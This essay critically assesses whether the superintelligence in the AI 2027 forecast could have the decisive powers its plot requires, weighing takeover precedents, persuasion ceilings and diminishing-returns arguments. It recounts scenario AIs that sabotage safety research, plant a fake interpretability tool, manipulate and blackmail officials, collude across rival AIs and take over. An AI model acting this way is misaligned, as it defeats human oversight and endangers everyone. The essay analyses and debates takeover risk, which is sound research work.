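# Would superintelligence have the decisive powers AI 2027 gives it?

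## What AI 2027 says its AIs can do, and when

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants and follows one American company as it automates its own research. In October 2027, when the company is close to building a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task), the story splits into two endings. In the "race ending", the company continues, the AI gains control of government, industry and the armed forces, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown ending", the company slows down long enough to make its AI trustworthy, and humans stay in charge, although a small committee holds the real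 power. Whether a superintelligence could do what the plot requires is a separate question from whether the dates are right.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In a rougher scenario from 2021, he predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though the team says he also got many things wrong. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen came from AI safety research, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over several times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible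 to them, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

AI 2027 follows two fictional companies. OpenBrain stands for whichever American firm is in the lead, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival, a few months behind for most of the story. By March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-3 that writes code better and faster than the best human programmers.

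### The race ending, date by date

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. A single copy running at human speed is already better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times the speed of human thought. Together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and they would make more if OpenBrain had enough computing power for their experiments. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its makers did not intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A joint committee of company and government representatives then votes 6 to 4 to keep using it.

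By November 2027 Agent-4 has designed its successor, Agent-5, around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. In AI research, Agent-5 is twice as far above the best human genius as that genius is above an ordinary OpenBrain scientist. It has had no special training in other fields, but it can quickly teach itself to outdo the top experts. Its first non-technical success is in office politics. It uses its access to the company's internal messages and email to work out what evidence would make the committee stop the project, and makes sure none appears. It also supplies reassuring evidence, including a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which returns accurate results in every test case and then falsely declares Agent-5's thoughts benign. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that the committee is not especially hard to persuade, because it had already decided that things were probably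 fine, nothing bad had happened since, and China was close behind.

In December 2027, cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 through a video avatar that is better company than any human, and nearly all of them do so for hours a day. Within a few months it will know everything important that happens in the company and the US government, and most senior officials will trust it as an adviser. It quietly uses this position by slanting its advice, brokering favours between politicians and perhaps blackmailing people when it is sure it won't be caught. Officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. AI 2027 says that, in hindsight, this was probably the last month in which people could realistically have kept control of their future.

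That verdict is about politics. AI 2027 says that in December 2027 humans still have a lead in physical capabilities and access to nuclear weapons. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but humans could still likely "pull the plug", so it waits. It cares more about reliability than speed, since a delay of a few years hardly matters on the timescale of its plans for space.

The physical build-up begins in 2028. By the middle of the year, Agent-5 thinks perhaps 200 times as fast as a person and is far beyond the best human minds in every field. It persuades the American military that China is using DeepCent's AI to build terrifying new weapons. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States. The two sides' AIs have already agreed to support each other against the humans. Both governments then set up special economic zones, where they waive regulation and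 let an AI plan the building of factories. Human workers do much of the early construction, and Agent-5 directs each step through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones produce some consumer goods and weapons, but most of their output is more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 they turn out a million new robots a month.

In 2029 America and China both have new arsenals, which include swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison infantry before anyone notices them, bird-sized drones to hunt the insects, interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and missiles that are harder to intercept. Neither country uses them in a war. The AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both nations but actually serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. By the end of the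 year the zones have spread around the world, and everyone understands that the robots would overpower humanity if the AIs turned hostile.

AI 2027 places the attack in mid-2030. By then the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 has had little trouble getting permission to expand into formerly human areas. After about three months of building around people, it decides they are too much in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which infect almost everyone without causing symptoms, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

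### How quickly the powers come

The timeline in AI 2027 can be counted from Agent-4, the first AI to surpass every human at AI research, or from December 2027, when superintelligence arrives according to the scenario's table of milestones.

| Power | Date in the race ending | After Agent-4 | After superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery of company politics | November 2027 | 2 months | 1 month before |
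| Adviser to senior officials | From December 2027, most of them within a few months | 3 months and up | None to a few months |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | About 15 months | About 12 months |
| New weapons on both sides | 2029 | 16 to 27 months | 13 to 24 months |
| Biological attack | Mid-2030 | Nearly 3 years | About 2½ years |

Only the political powers in the table can fairly be said to arrive "within months". Agent-5 controls the committee a month before it meets the definition of superintelligence, and it is advising the cabinet as soon as it meets that definition. The robots come more than a year after Agent-4, and the killing comes nearly three years after Agent-4.

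The later dates in AI 2027 include both physical and deliberate delays. Factories need equipment that somebody has to buy, ship and assemble. Consensus-1 also "waits unusually long (by human standards)" before its betrayal, because more power gives it a better chance of success. Mid-2030 is therefore when the AI chooses to strike, and AI 2027 doesn't estimate the earliest date at which it could have struck and won. Critics who argue that the attack would need longer preparation than the plot allows are disputing a schedule that already has some margin. The figure of a million robots a month has no such margin, because Agent-5 is building as fast as it can.

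### The same powers in the slowdown ending

AI 2027 gives its AIs much the same abilities in the happier branch. Here the committee votes 6 to 4 the other way, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a new line of systems whose reasoning humans can read, at least at first. By February 2028 one of these, Safer-3, is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. When its makers ask for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers plans for making and releasing mirror life, an organism whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. Releasing it would probably destroy the biosphere. With a state's resources, Safer-3 could also easily outdo the CIA at mass influence campaigns. Its successor, Safer-4, appears in April 2028 and is the first superintelligence in this branch.

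In the slowdown ending, robots arrive sooner than in the race ending, even though superintelligence arrives four months later. Special economic zones open in the US and China in early 2028, and output of new robots of every kind, from humanoids to assembly-line machinery, is on course to reach a million a month by the middle of the year, about half a year earlier than in the race ending. Part of the gap may come from differences in what counts as a robot, and the earlier figure is a projection by people inside the story. Still, a gap this large between AI 2027's own two endings is a reason to read the figure as an order of magnitude.

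The AIs also have political influence in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI. American and Chinese diplomats keep holding summits while the AIs steer the talks on both sides. Around 2030, after years of planning, the two countries' superintelligences bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup with the help of drones. The two endings differ in whom the AIs obey, but both depend on superintelligence being able to do such things.

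### What the authors do not claim

AI 2027 says that in mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond human geniuses in every field but has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions. It makes up for this by having read every book on every subject, reasoning at length about each decision, and learning faster than any human. For a short period, some people are still better at some niche skills. AI 2027 therefore accepts that experience matters and that an AI needs time to acquire it, but assumes that an AI needs much less time than people do.

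AI 2027 depicts Agent-5 doing ordinary lobbying and corporate politics extremely well, with advice that really is better and faster than anyone else's. Appendix O, which covers superpersuasion (persuasive ability beyond that of the best humans), deliberately does not claim that a superintelligence could convince any person of any proposition. It says it is uncertain whether a superintelligence could get even a typical individual to betray their country by typing at them, and the plot includes no such feats. It also maintains that the plot would hold up even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

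The third disclaimer covers the whole later part of the story. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 extend measured trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 onwards, AI speeds up AI research. The story gives the systems one year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks, and the authors think this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At the point where the endings divide, Appendix L compares the exercise to predicting the moves of a chess player much better than oneself. The team chose concrete moves anyway, because they thought an abstract claim that the AI would somehow find a way to win would have lost much of the project's value, and they say they are not particularly attached to the result. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible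 as it could be at that level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes the whole less likely to come true.

Showing that one step is improbable, such as the dozen pathogens with a chemical trigger, does little to refute the scenario, because AI 2027 offers that step as one example of what a much more capable AI might do. A good objection would have to argue that no route of that general kind exists, or that every such route is slow. But a forecast that can replace any failed step with an unnamed better one is hard to test, so the evidence for it has to come from outside the story.

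The authors' expected dates have moved later and then partway back. According to a note in *AI 2027*, a July 2025 update made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the project's next update reported slightly shorter timelines again.

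### Superintelligence, decisive advantage and three questions

The milestone table in *AI 2027* defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". This definition ranks the system above the best human strategist or virologist, but doesn't specify how much a better strategist or virologist could get done. It also covers only cognitive tasks and doesn't include having factories, missiles or laboratories. A superintelligence without these has to build them or get somebody to hand them over, which is why politics comes first in the plot.

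A decisive advantage is enough power to impose one's will on everyone else despite their resistance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in this field with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. AI 2027 uses a similar phrase about states on its summary page, where the leading country by default gains a "decisive technological and military advantage" over the rest. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what weapons the other side has and how soon it notices. A superintelligence may have no decisive advantage over another superintelligence. In the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal because they would rather not fight each other.

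Arguments over the scenario often confuse three questions about each power: whether it is possible at all, whether it could come that fast, and whether it would be enough to win. The main question differs between powers. For the pathogens of 2030, it is possibility, since it is far from obvious that biology allows an infection to spread silently through nearly all of humanity and then kill on a signal. For the robots, it is speed. American factories already build about a million cars a month, so the scenario's production volume is plausible, but reaching it within a year of superintelligence is doubtful. The weapons of 2029 could be possible and quick to build but still not give either country a victory, because both have them.

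Answering one of these questions may not settle the others. If the robots took ten years, the race ending would happen later, but an AI as patient as Consensus-1 could wait, provided nobody found it out in the meantime. Delay protects people only if they use it to notice what the AI is doing while they can still switch it off, or to build defences before it has the means to attack.

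## The case that superintelligence would be overwhelming

AI 2027 attributes its AIs' power to several advantages that multiply one another. The AIs think better and faster than people, they run in hundreds of thousands of copies, and the copies share what they learn. A company has to recruit human experts and train them for years, and it loses much of what they know when they leave, whereas OpenBrain can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow.

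### Better minds in large numbers

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that evolution left room for improvement on the human mind. Evolution works through small changes that each have to help immediately, so it can get stuck with a mediocre design such as the human eye, and the size of the birth canal limits the size of the brain. Developers train AIs by a similar series of small adjustments. In the story, Agent-4 gets past this limit by working out how its own circuits function and rewriting many of them as orderly code, which produces Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues use arithmetic as an example. Language models are much worse at it than calculators, but a designer who fully understood a model could build a calculator into it. The example works well for operations that already have an exact method, but nobody has one for reading a politician's mood or choosing a strategy, so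 the gains there are harder to predict.

The advantages of speed and copying are easier to quantify. In AI 2027, Agent-5 reaches 200 times human speed by mid-2028, so each copy can do a century of thinking in six months. OpenBrain starts with 400,000 copies in November 2027. If that many ran at the later speed, they would do 80 million person-years of thinking every year, about as much as half the American labour force, and each copy would be far more capable than a human worker.

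The figures for Agent-4 suggest that much of this thinking may achieve little. Its 300,000 copies, running at 50 times human speed, do the thinking of 15 million people. OpenBrain had about 3,000 employees at the beginning of 2026, so its thinking capacity has grown 5,000-fold, even before counting quality. But its research goes only about 50 times faster, because the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Politics is also slowed, because a senator talking to Agent-5 still thinks at normal human speed.

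Shared memory may matter more than speed in politics. AI 2027 describes the copies of Agent-5 as "a near-perfect hive mind" linked by a global memory bank. A copy advising a senator can use what another copy learned from a cabinet secretary an hour earlier, and copies that handle classified material have hidden ways of passing secrets to the rest. A human conspiracy of that size would almost certainly leak, because its members would have their own careers and consciences. The scenario's AIs have far fewer internal factions than any human organisation. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since that happens all the time in research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence.

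Even some people who share the fears behind AI 2027 doubt that coordination would be so smooth. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, predicts "managerial bloat", in which combining the work of so many AIs takes exponentially more computing power. Its author also expects groups of copies to talk one another into rebellion, and the rebellion to spread. Because the copies share a design, they also share the same blind spots, so an investigator who learns how to catch one copy lying may have learned how to catch them all.

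The American and Chinese AIs in the race ending also coordinate, although they have different makers and goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that AIs could make firmer agreements than governments can. Two superintelligences could design a successor bound to a treaty and replace themselves with it step by step. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as its rival. But the two AIs in the story reach their first understanding in 2028, before a successor exists to enforce it, and the story doesn't explain what holds them to it until then.

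Readers discussed the same problem when Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered a critique by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Another reader suggested that one of them might do better by siding with people if they offered it, say, 80 per cent of all future resources for defeating the others. Thane Ruthenis answered that people couldn't enforce such a bargain, because any tool for checking it would come from the AI itself. His objection is strong if people have no trustworthy AI of their own, as the race ending assumes.

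### Politics and engineering as learnable skills

Scott Alexander gives his own version of the argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and notes that the rest of the team may not agree with it. He calls persuasion and politics "trainable skills", and expects superintelligences to "generally get what they want" if they are better than humans at all trainable skills. He treats charisma as an ordinary ability. Some people probably have more of it because they learn more from each social encounter, and an AI that learns efficiently could do the same. Even if an AI could be no more persuasive than the best humans, it could combine Bill Clinton's charm with Otto von Bismarck's statecraft and Steve Jobs's gift for inspiring followers.

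The weak step in this argument is from being better than everyone to getting what one wants. Excellent politicians lose elections and negotiations, because the result also depends on their opponents, what other people want, and luck. A superintelligence should lose less often, but the argument doesn't show how much less. *AI 2027* makes persuasion easier for its AIs by giving them listeners who already want to hear that the project is safe.

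Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention the AI Box experiment, a game devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. One player acts as an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement, and the other acts as its guard, who can win just by refusing to let it out. Kokotajlo and colleagues find it amazing that some guards have lost. The game shows that people can misjudge how firm they will be. But it has involved few players, who chose to take part and had little at stake, so it is poor evidence about how officials would guard a real system.

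Alexander's case on engineering depends on superintelligence arriving before the physical economy has changed much. Sceptics expect AI progress and factory-building to hold each other back for decades, since better AI needs more chips and more chips need more factories. In *AI 2027*, research on algorithms produces superintelligence first, and hundreds of thousands of superhuman engineers then start work on the factories at once. They need only money, permission and existing plants. Alexander thinks they would get all three, because investors would hardly refuse a superintelligence and governments would fear falling behind China.

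Alexander and his co-authors disagree about how fast superintelligence could automate industry. He is "skeptical" of the scenario's very fast pace, though he grants that Kokotajlo and the others have researched the question carefully and that he can offer only "vague heuristics" against it. The United States took about three years to convert its industry in the Second World War, and his main example is Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run. *AI 2027* has superintelligence do the equivalent in about one year. A reader in a question session on Astral Codex Ten illustrated the difficulty well by imagining a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann in a data centre. They might finish the purely intellectual part of a manufacturing problem almost instantly, but it would be unclear how fast they could get through the physical trials.

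### The bell-curve argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think human persuaders are already close to the ceiling, the best result any agent could reach, however intelligent. Alexander replies that this would be a "crazy coincidence". Many human traits follow a bell curve, with most people near the average and fewer and fewer towards either end. Statisticians measure distance from the average in standard deviations, and about one person in a billion is six above it. Alexander puts Clinton's charisma and Usain Bolt's sprinting at about that level.

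How far the best person stands above the average depends on how many people there are. If an ability follows a bell curve, the best of *n* people will typically be a little less than √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean, which is about 6.3 for eight billion people and about 5.2 for eight million. With a thousandth of today's population, the human record in most things would therefore be lower, even though the physical limits would be the same. So there is no reason for the best human's ability to coincide with a natural limit.

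Alexander also argues that when a few people far outperform the rest, this suggests that the limit on that ability is higher still. If the physical limit on speed were 15 miles an hour, many athletes would run at exactly 15 and nobody would stand out. Bolt does stand out, and the real limit, the speed of light, is more than 20 million times his top speed. By analogy, Clinton's lead over ordinary people suggests that charisma can exceed his level too.

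This is good evidence against a ceiling exactly at the human record, but it is stronger for running than for charisma, which has no natural unit like miles per hour. Psychologists rank people's results on intelligence tests and then fit the scores to a bell curve, so the curve's shape is not evidence for or against a limit. Anyone who built a charisma scale would probably have to do the same.

Muscles, tendons and the grip of a shoe limit a runner to far less than the speed of light, so that is also the wrong limit to use. The bell curve doesn't show how far above Bolt's speed the real limit lies. People went faster than Bolt by building cars. An AI may likewise be free of limits that come from the human brain, but then the argument is about what AIs can do, and the distribution of human talent is no longer very relevant.

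The bell curve also ranks people without showing what a higher rank lets them achieve. A perfect noughts and crosses player can only draw against a careful ten-year-old. A weather forecaster with unlimited intelligence would still lack measurements of most of the atmosphere. Once a good speaker has persuaded everyone who was open to an idea, a better speaker has only the stubborn left, and it takes experiments to find out how many of them can be persuaded.

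Relative skill matters a great deal in contests. A lobbyist only has to be better than the lobbyist on the other side. The argument is therefore stronger for politics and war, where the AI has to beat people, than for biology and factory-building, where it has to deal with the physical world. But contests also depend on what each side starts with. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen or rooks will usually lose to a competent club player. A new superintelligence has no army or factories, so its skill would have to make up for an enormous disadvantage in resources.

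### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Five years before *AI 2027*, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that history contains such cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out against an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large as his to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his army. In 1520 he had to fight his way out of the capital, Tenochtitlán, with heavy losses. He came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, and won.

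Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped its ruler and gave orders through him. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons.

Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, thinks that technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He credits the rest to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. The conquerors won even though they knew little about the places they invaded and spent much of their time fighting one another. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over without any new physical technology, since better software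 for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda might be enough. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers eventually becoming the real rulers.

Kokotajlo refined the idea in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, where he described conquest as a diplomatic process that starts small, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. The conqueror never has to be stronger than everyone else at once. The example reappears in *AI 2027*, where American officials worry less about what an escaped AI could do alone than about it allying with a foreign enemy, and a footnote cites Cortés.

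Historians give the conquerors less credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall stresses that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. According to one study cited in the textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*, much of the Inca elite welcomed the invaders as liberators. These findings support Kokotajlo's view that conquest works through alliances. But they weaken his view that cunning was decisive, since the Tlaxcalans, who supplied most of Cortés's army, had their own reasons to destroy Tenochtitlán and may have been using him as much as he was using them.

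Smallpox killed many people on all sides in Mexico before the final assault, and Pizarro arrived during both a plague and a civil war. After readers objected, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. His best reply is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war but wanted only ports. In *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist J.C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period, and that they controlled the sea because many local rulers cared little about it. StrategyPage's review of the book, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, points out that the western European powers won notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease was more decisive than arms. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small coastal footholds.

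Some scholars give more credit to the conquerors' abilities. Hennessy, a historian of the Caribbean, lists their military and diplomatic skills and their technology among the causes of the conquest, alongside disease. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review of Restall's book in Times Higher Education, says he underrates cavalry, against which the native armies had no effective defence. Hennessy also notes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic and jungle peoples remained unconquered for centuries. Kidnapping an emperor helps an invader only if people obey the emperor. *AI 2027* also describes a highly centralised target, in which one committee controls the leading AI and a few officials decide how far to trust it.

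It is harder to assess how much of the conquistadors' success was luck. Kokotajlo denies picking his cases to suit the argument, pointing out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But he believes that Pizarro learned from Cortés, so the two successes are hardly independent. In the talk he said that the conquistadors came close to being wiped out several times, and that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions found little and died of starvation or similar causes. An AI as cautious as Agent-5, which turns down a coup it could plausibly carry out, would need far better odds than Cortés accepted.

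The precedents show that a conqueror can begin with less power than everyone else combined. They are weaker evidence that a takeover would be fast. Cortés took Tenochtitlán in just over two years, but by Kokotajlo's account Spain did not fully control the Inca lands until 1572, four decades after Pizarro arrived. A superintelligence would also, at first, depend on the people it was trying to overpower for its electricity, a constraint that Cortés and Pizarro did not face.

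### Means that nobody can name

Yudkowsky has long made the stronger claim that a superintelligence would find methods no human could name in advance. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to *AI 2027* in the discussion with Kokotajlo. Buterin had argued that none of the AI's possible tools, including biotechnology, hacking and persuasion, was sure to succeed. Demski answered that whatever mechanism a misaligned superintelligence chose would probably be better than any plan people could devise.

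The MIRI essay also argues that *AI 2027* is too cautious about technology. It treats the game as "basically over" once Agent-5 can influence the people who control it. It predicts that crude nanotechnology, meaning molecular-scale machines, would come earlier than in the scenario, and questions whether mosquito-sized killer drones would be so hard to make. It adds that the AI wouldn't need a special pathogen, since ordinary robots could do the killing. However, it argues that destroying the biosphere with mirror life would be harder than *AI 2027* suggests.

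Demski is right that any list of weapons people write down is incomplete. In 1900, nobody could have put the atomic bomb on it. But the same logic would also "prove" that a superintelligence could build a perpetual motion machine or predict next year's lottery numbers. A superintelligence can only find solutions that exist, so Demski needs a separate reason to believe that a winning plan exists. Chess players have such a reason, because they know from millions of games that a stronger player can usually beat a weaker one from an equal start. They also know that no amount of skill will win with a bare king against a king and queen, but nobody has a comparable record for AI takeovers.

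The claim is hard to test directly, but evidence about known methods is still relevant. If experts examine ten methods of takeover and find that none would work, an eleventh becomes somewhat less likely to work, especially if the same obstacle rules out all ten. Slow construction could be such an obstacle, and so could the AI's dependence on power stations that people control. Answering every such finding by saying that the AI would think of something else makes the claim impossible to refute. Another reader in the discussion, Gavin Runeblade, suspected that arguments over particular mechanisms are really about how much smarter than people the AI would be. He is probably right about many of them, which would explain why technical details so rarely change anyone's mind.

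Kokotajlo's position is more limited than Demski's. He admits that real events would be messier than those in *AI 2027*, and can imagine a war in place of a single biological strike. He still thinks the outlook would be grim if the first superintelligence were deceptive and had won the trust of its company and the American government. By then, he writes, the AIs "are the superior player AND they have the better hand of cards". The cards are the data centres, factories and military commands that people have handed over. His forecast therefore requires the AI to succeed politically first, but it doesn't require a weapon that nobody has thought of.

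## The case for diminishing returns to intelligence

The AIs in *AI 2027* could outperform any human and still not win if intelligence has diminishing returns, meaning that past some level, more intelligence adds less and less to what an agent can achieve. The best-known version of this argument is in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who think human persuaders are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. They make this argument while accepting that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

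### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think "intelligence" is the wrong thing to measure, because nobody has defined it well across species or put it on a single scale. They instead distinguish capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, from power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. An AI that can draw up an excellent plan for a factory is capable, but it has little power until somebody gives it land, money and workers.

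Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is human history. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and technology let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. They expect AI to extend human power in the same way, so they compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

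This leads them to a different view of safety. In their view, a disaster would happen only if AIs first turned their capabilities into power and people then lost control of them. Those who fear superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unstoppable, so they concentrate on giving the AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop the first step with audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the computer-security rule of "least privilege", which gives each program only the access its task requires. OpenBrain breaks that rule badly when it lets Agent-5 read the company's internal messages.

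But if tools and knowledge made humans powerful, as the historical argument claims, an AI that invents tools and gathers knowledge faster than people could become powerful the same way. *AI 2027* accepts that intelligence alone isn't enough, since its AIs spend years acquiring factories and permission to expand. The disagreement is over whether people would give AIs those factories and that permission.

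Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring human approval of every AI decision usually fails, because people approve decisions without checking them or lose to less careful competitors. They expect market forces to favour other kinds of control, since a poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. That seems right for an unreliable AI, but it is less reassuring about Agent-5, which does excellent work and hides its disloyalty. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explicitly excludes military AI, although the armed forces are central to AI 2027's race ending.

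In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander, Kokotajlo and their colleagues reply to the objection that intelligence is hard to define. They cite a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and others, which uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too, since a very long, thin snake is bigger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. But a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, and the team thinks a wide enough gap in intelligence would be just as obvious. This answers the complaint about definitions well, but it leaves open how much the more intelligent party could get done.

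The two sides also disagree about how quickly people would come to rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to cautious institutions such as hospitals, where one tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project replies that individuals bypass their institutions. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It adds that the scenario mostly needs quick adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

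Narayanan and Kapoor respond to figures on officials' use of AI by distinguishing access to a tool from reliance on it. In their original essay, they noted that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they repeat that meaningful integration takes time even when access is instant. They also say that middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find because the two sides make different assumptions about cause and effect. The figures on officials show that they will consult an AI without waiting for a formal policy, but not that they would let it run a factory or an army.

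### Why few tasks resemble chess

Chess programs are so much better than people that a human partner can hardly improve on their moves. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, because chess rewards fast calculation over long sequences of moves, and they think few real-world tasks reward it in the same way. When a task does require superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

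In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many other tasks, much of the remaining error is "irreducible" because it comes from chance. If humans already perform close to that limit, AI has little room to do better. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two such tasks. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. The other is persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the forecasting prediction is slightly vague, because they haven't decided how much to allow for small human faults such as poor calibration, as when a forecaster says "80 per cent" about things that happen 70 per cent of the time.

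Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose all the available information makes an event 70 per cent likely. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is the irreducible error. A forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22.

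In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Skill can reduce only the second term. In the example, the forecaster who says 60 per cent has made three quarters of the possible improvement on a coin-flip guess, and unlimited intelligence would lower the expected score by only another 0.01.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply a similar idea to strategy. They argue that extra intelligence helps a lot with short, well-defined tasks but less with long-range planning, because the world is chaotic. They present this as more likely true than false. If they are right, an AI with a secret twenty-year plan would have only a modest advantage over people who use AI tools for each short task as it comes up.

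The mathematics of chaos gives their argument some support. In a chaotic system, small errors keep doubling. Suppose they double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once its initial error has grown a thousandfold. Ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000, so the forecast will last about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would add only another 20 days. Weather forecasts have a limit of this kind and become random after about 15 days, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

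But a strategist, unlike a weather forecaster, can respond to events. Agent-5 doesn't need to know in 2027 how a senator will vote in 2029 if it can adjust its approach every week. An agent with enough influence can also make the future more predictable by controlling part of it. Chaos therefore limits detailed long-range plans much more than it limits an agent that keeps adjusting its plans to reach a fixed goal.

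### How small advantages add up

The Brier example, in which a better forecaster looks almost useless, describes a single event. Suppose instead that one side has a 55 per cent chance of winning each of 101 independent contests, such as elections in separate districts. The advantage would be hard to notice in any one district, but the side would win a majority of them about 84 per cent of the time. It would win 55.55 districts on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so it would have to do about one standard deviation worse than average to lose its majority. With 1,001 contests, its chance of winning a majority rises above 99.9 per cent.

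The result depends heavily on the districts voting independently. A recession or scandal can move them all in the same direction, and if they always voted alike, the chance of a majority would fall back to 55 per cent. Agent-5 has a similar weakness, because if one official caught it lying, all the others would have a reason to stop trusting it.

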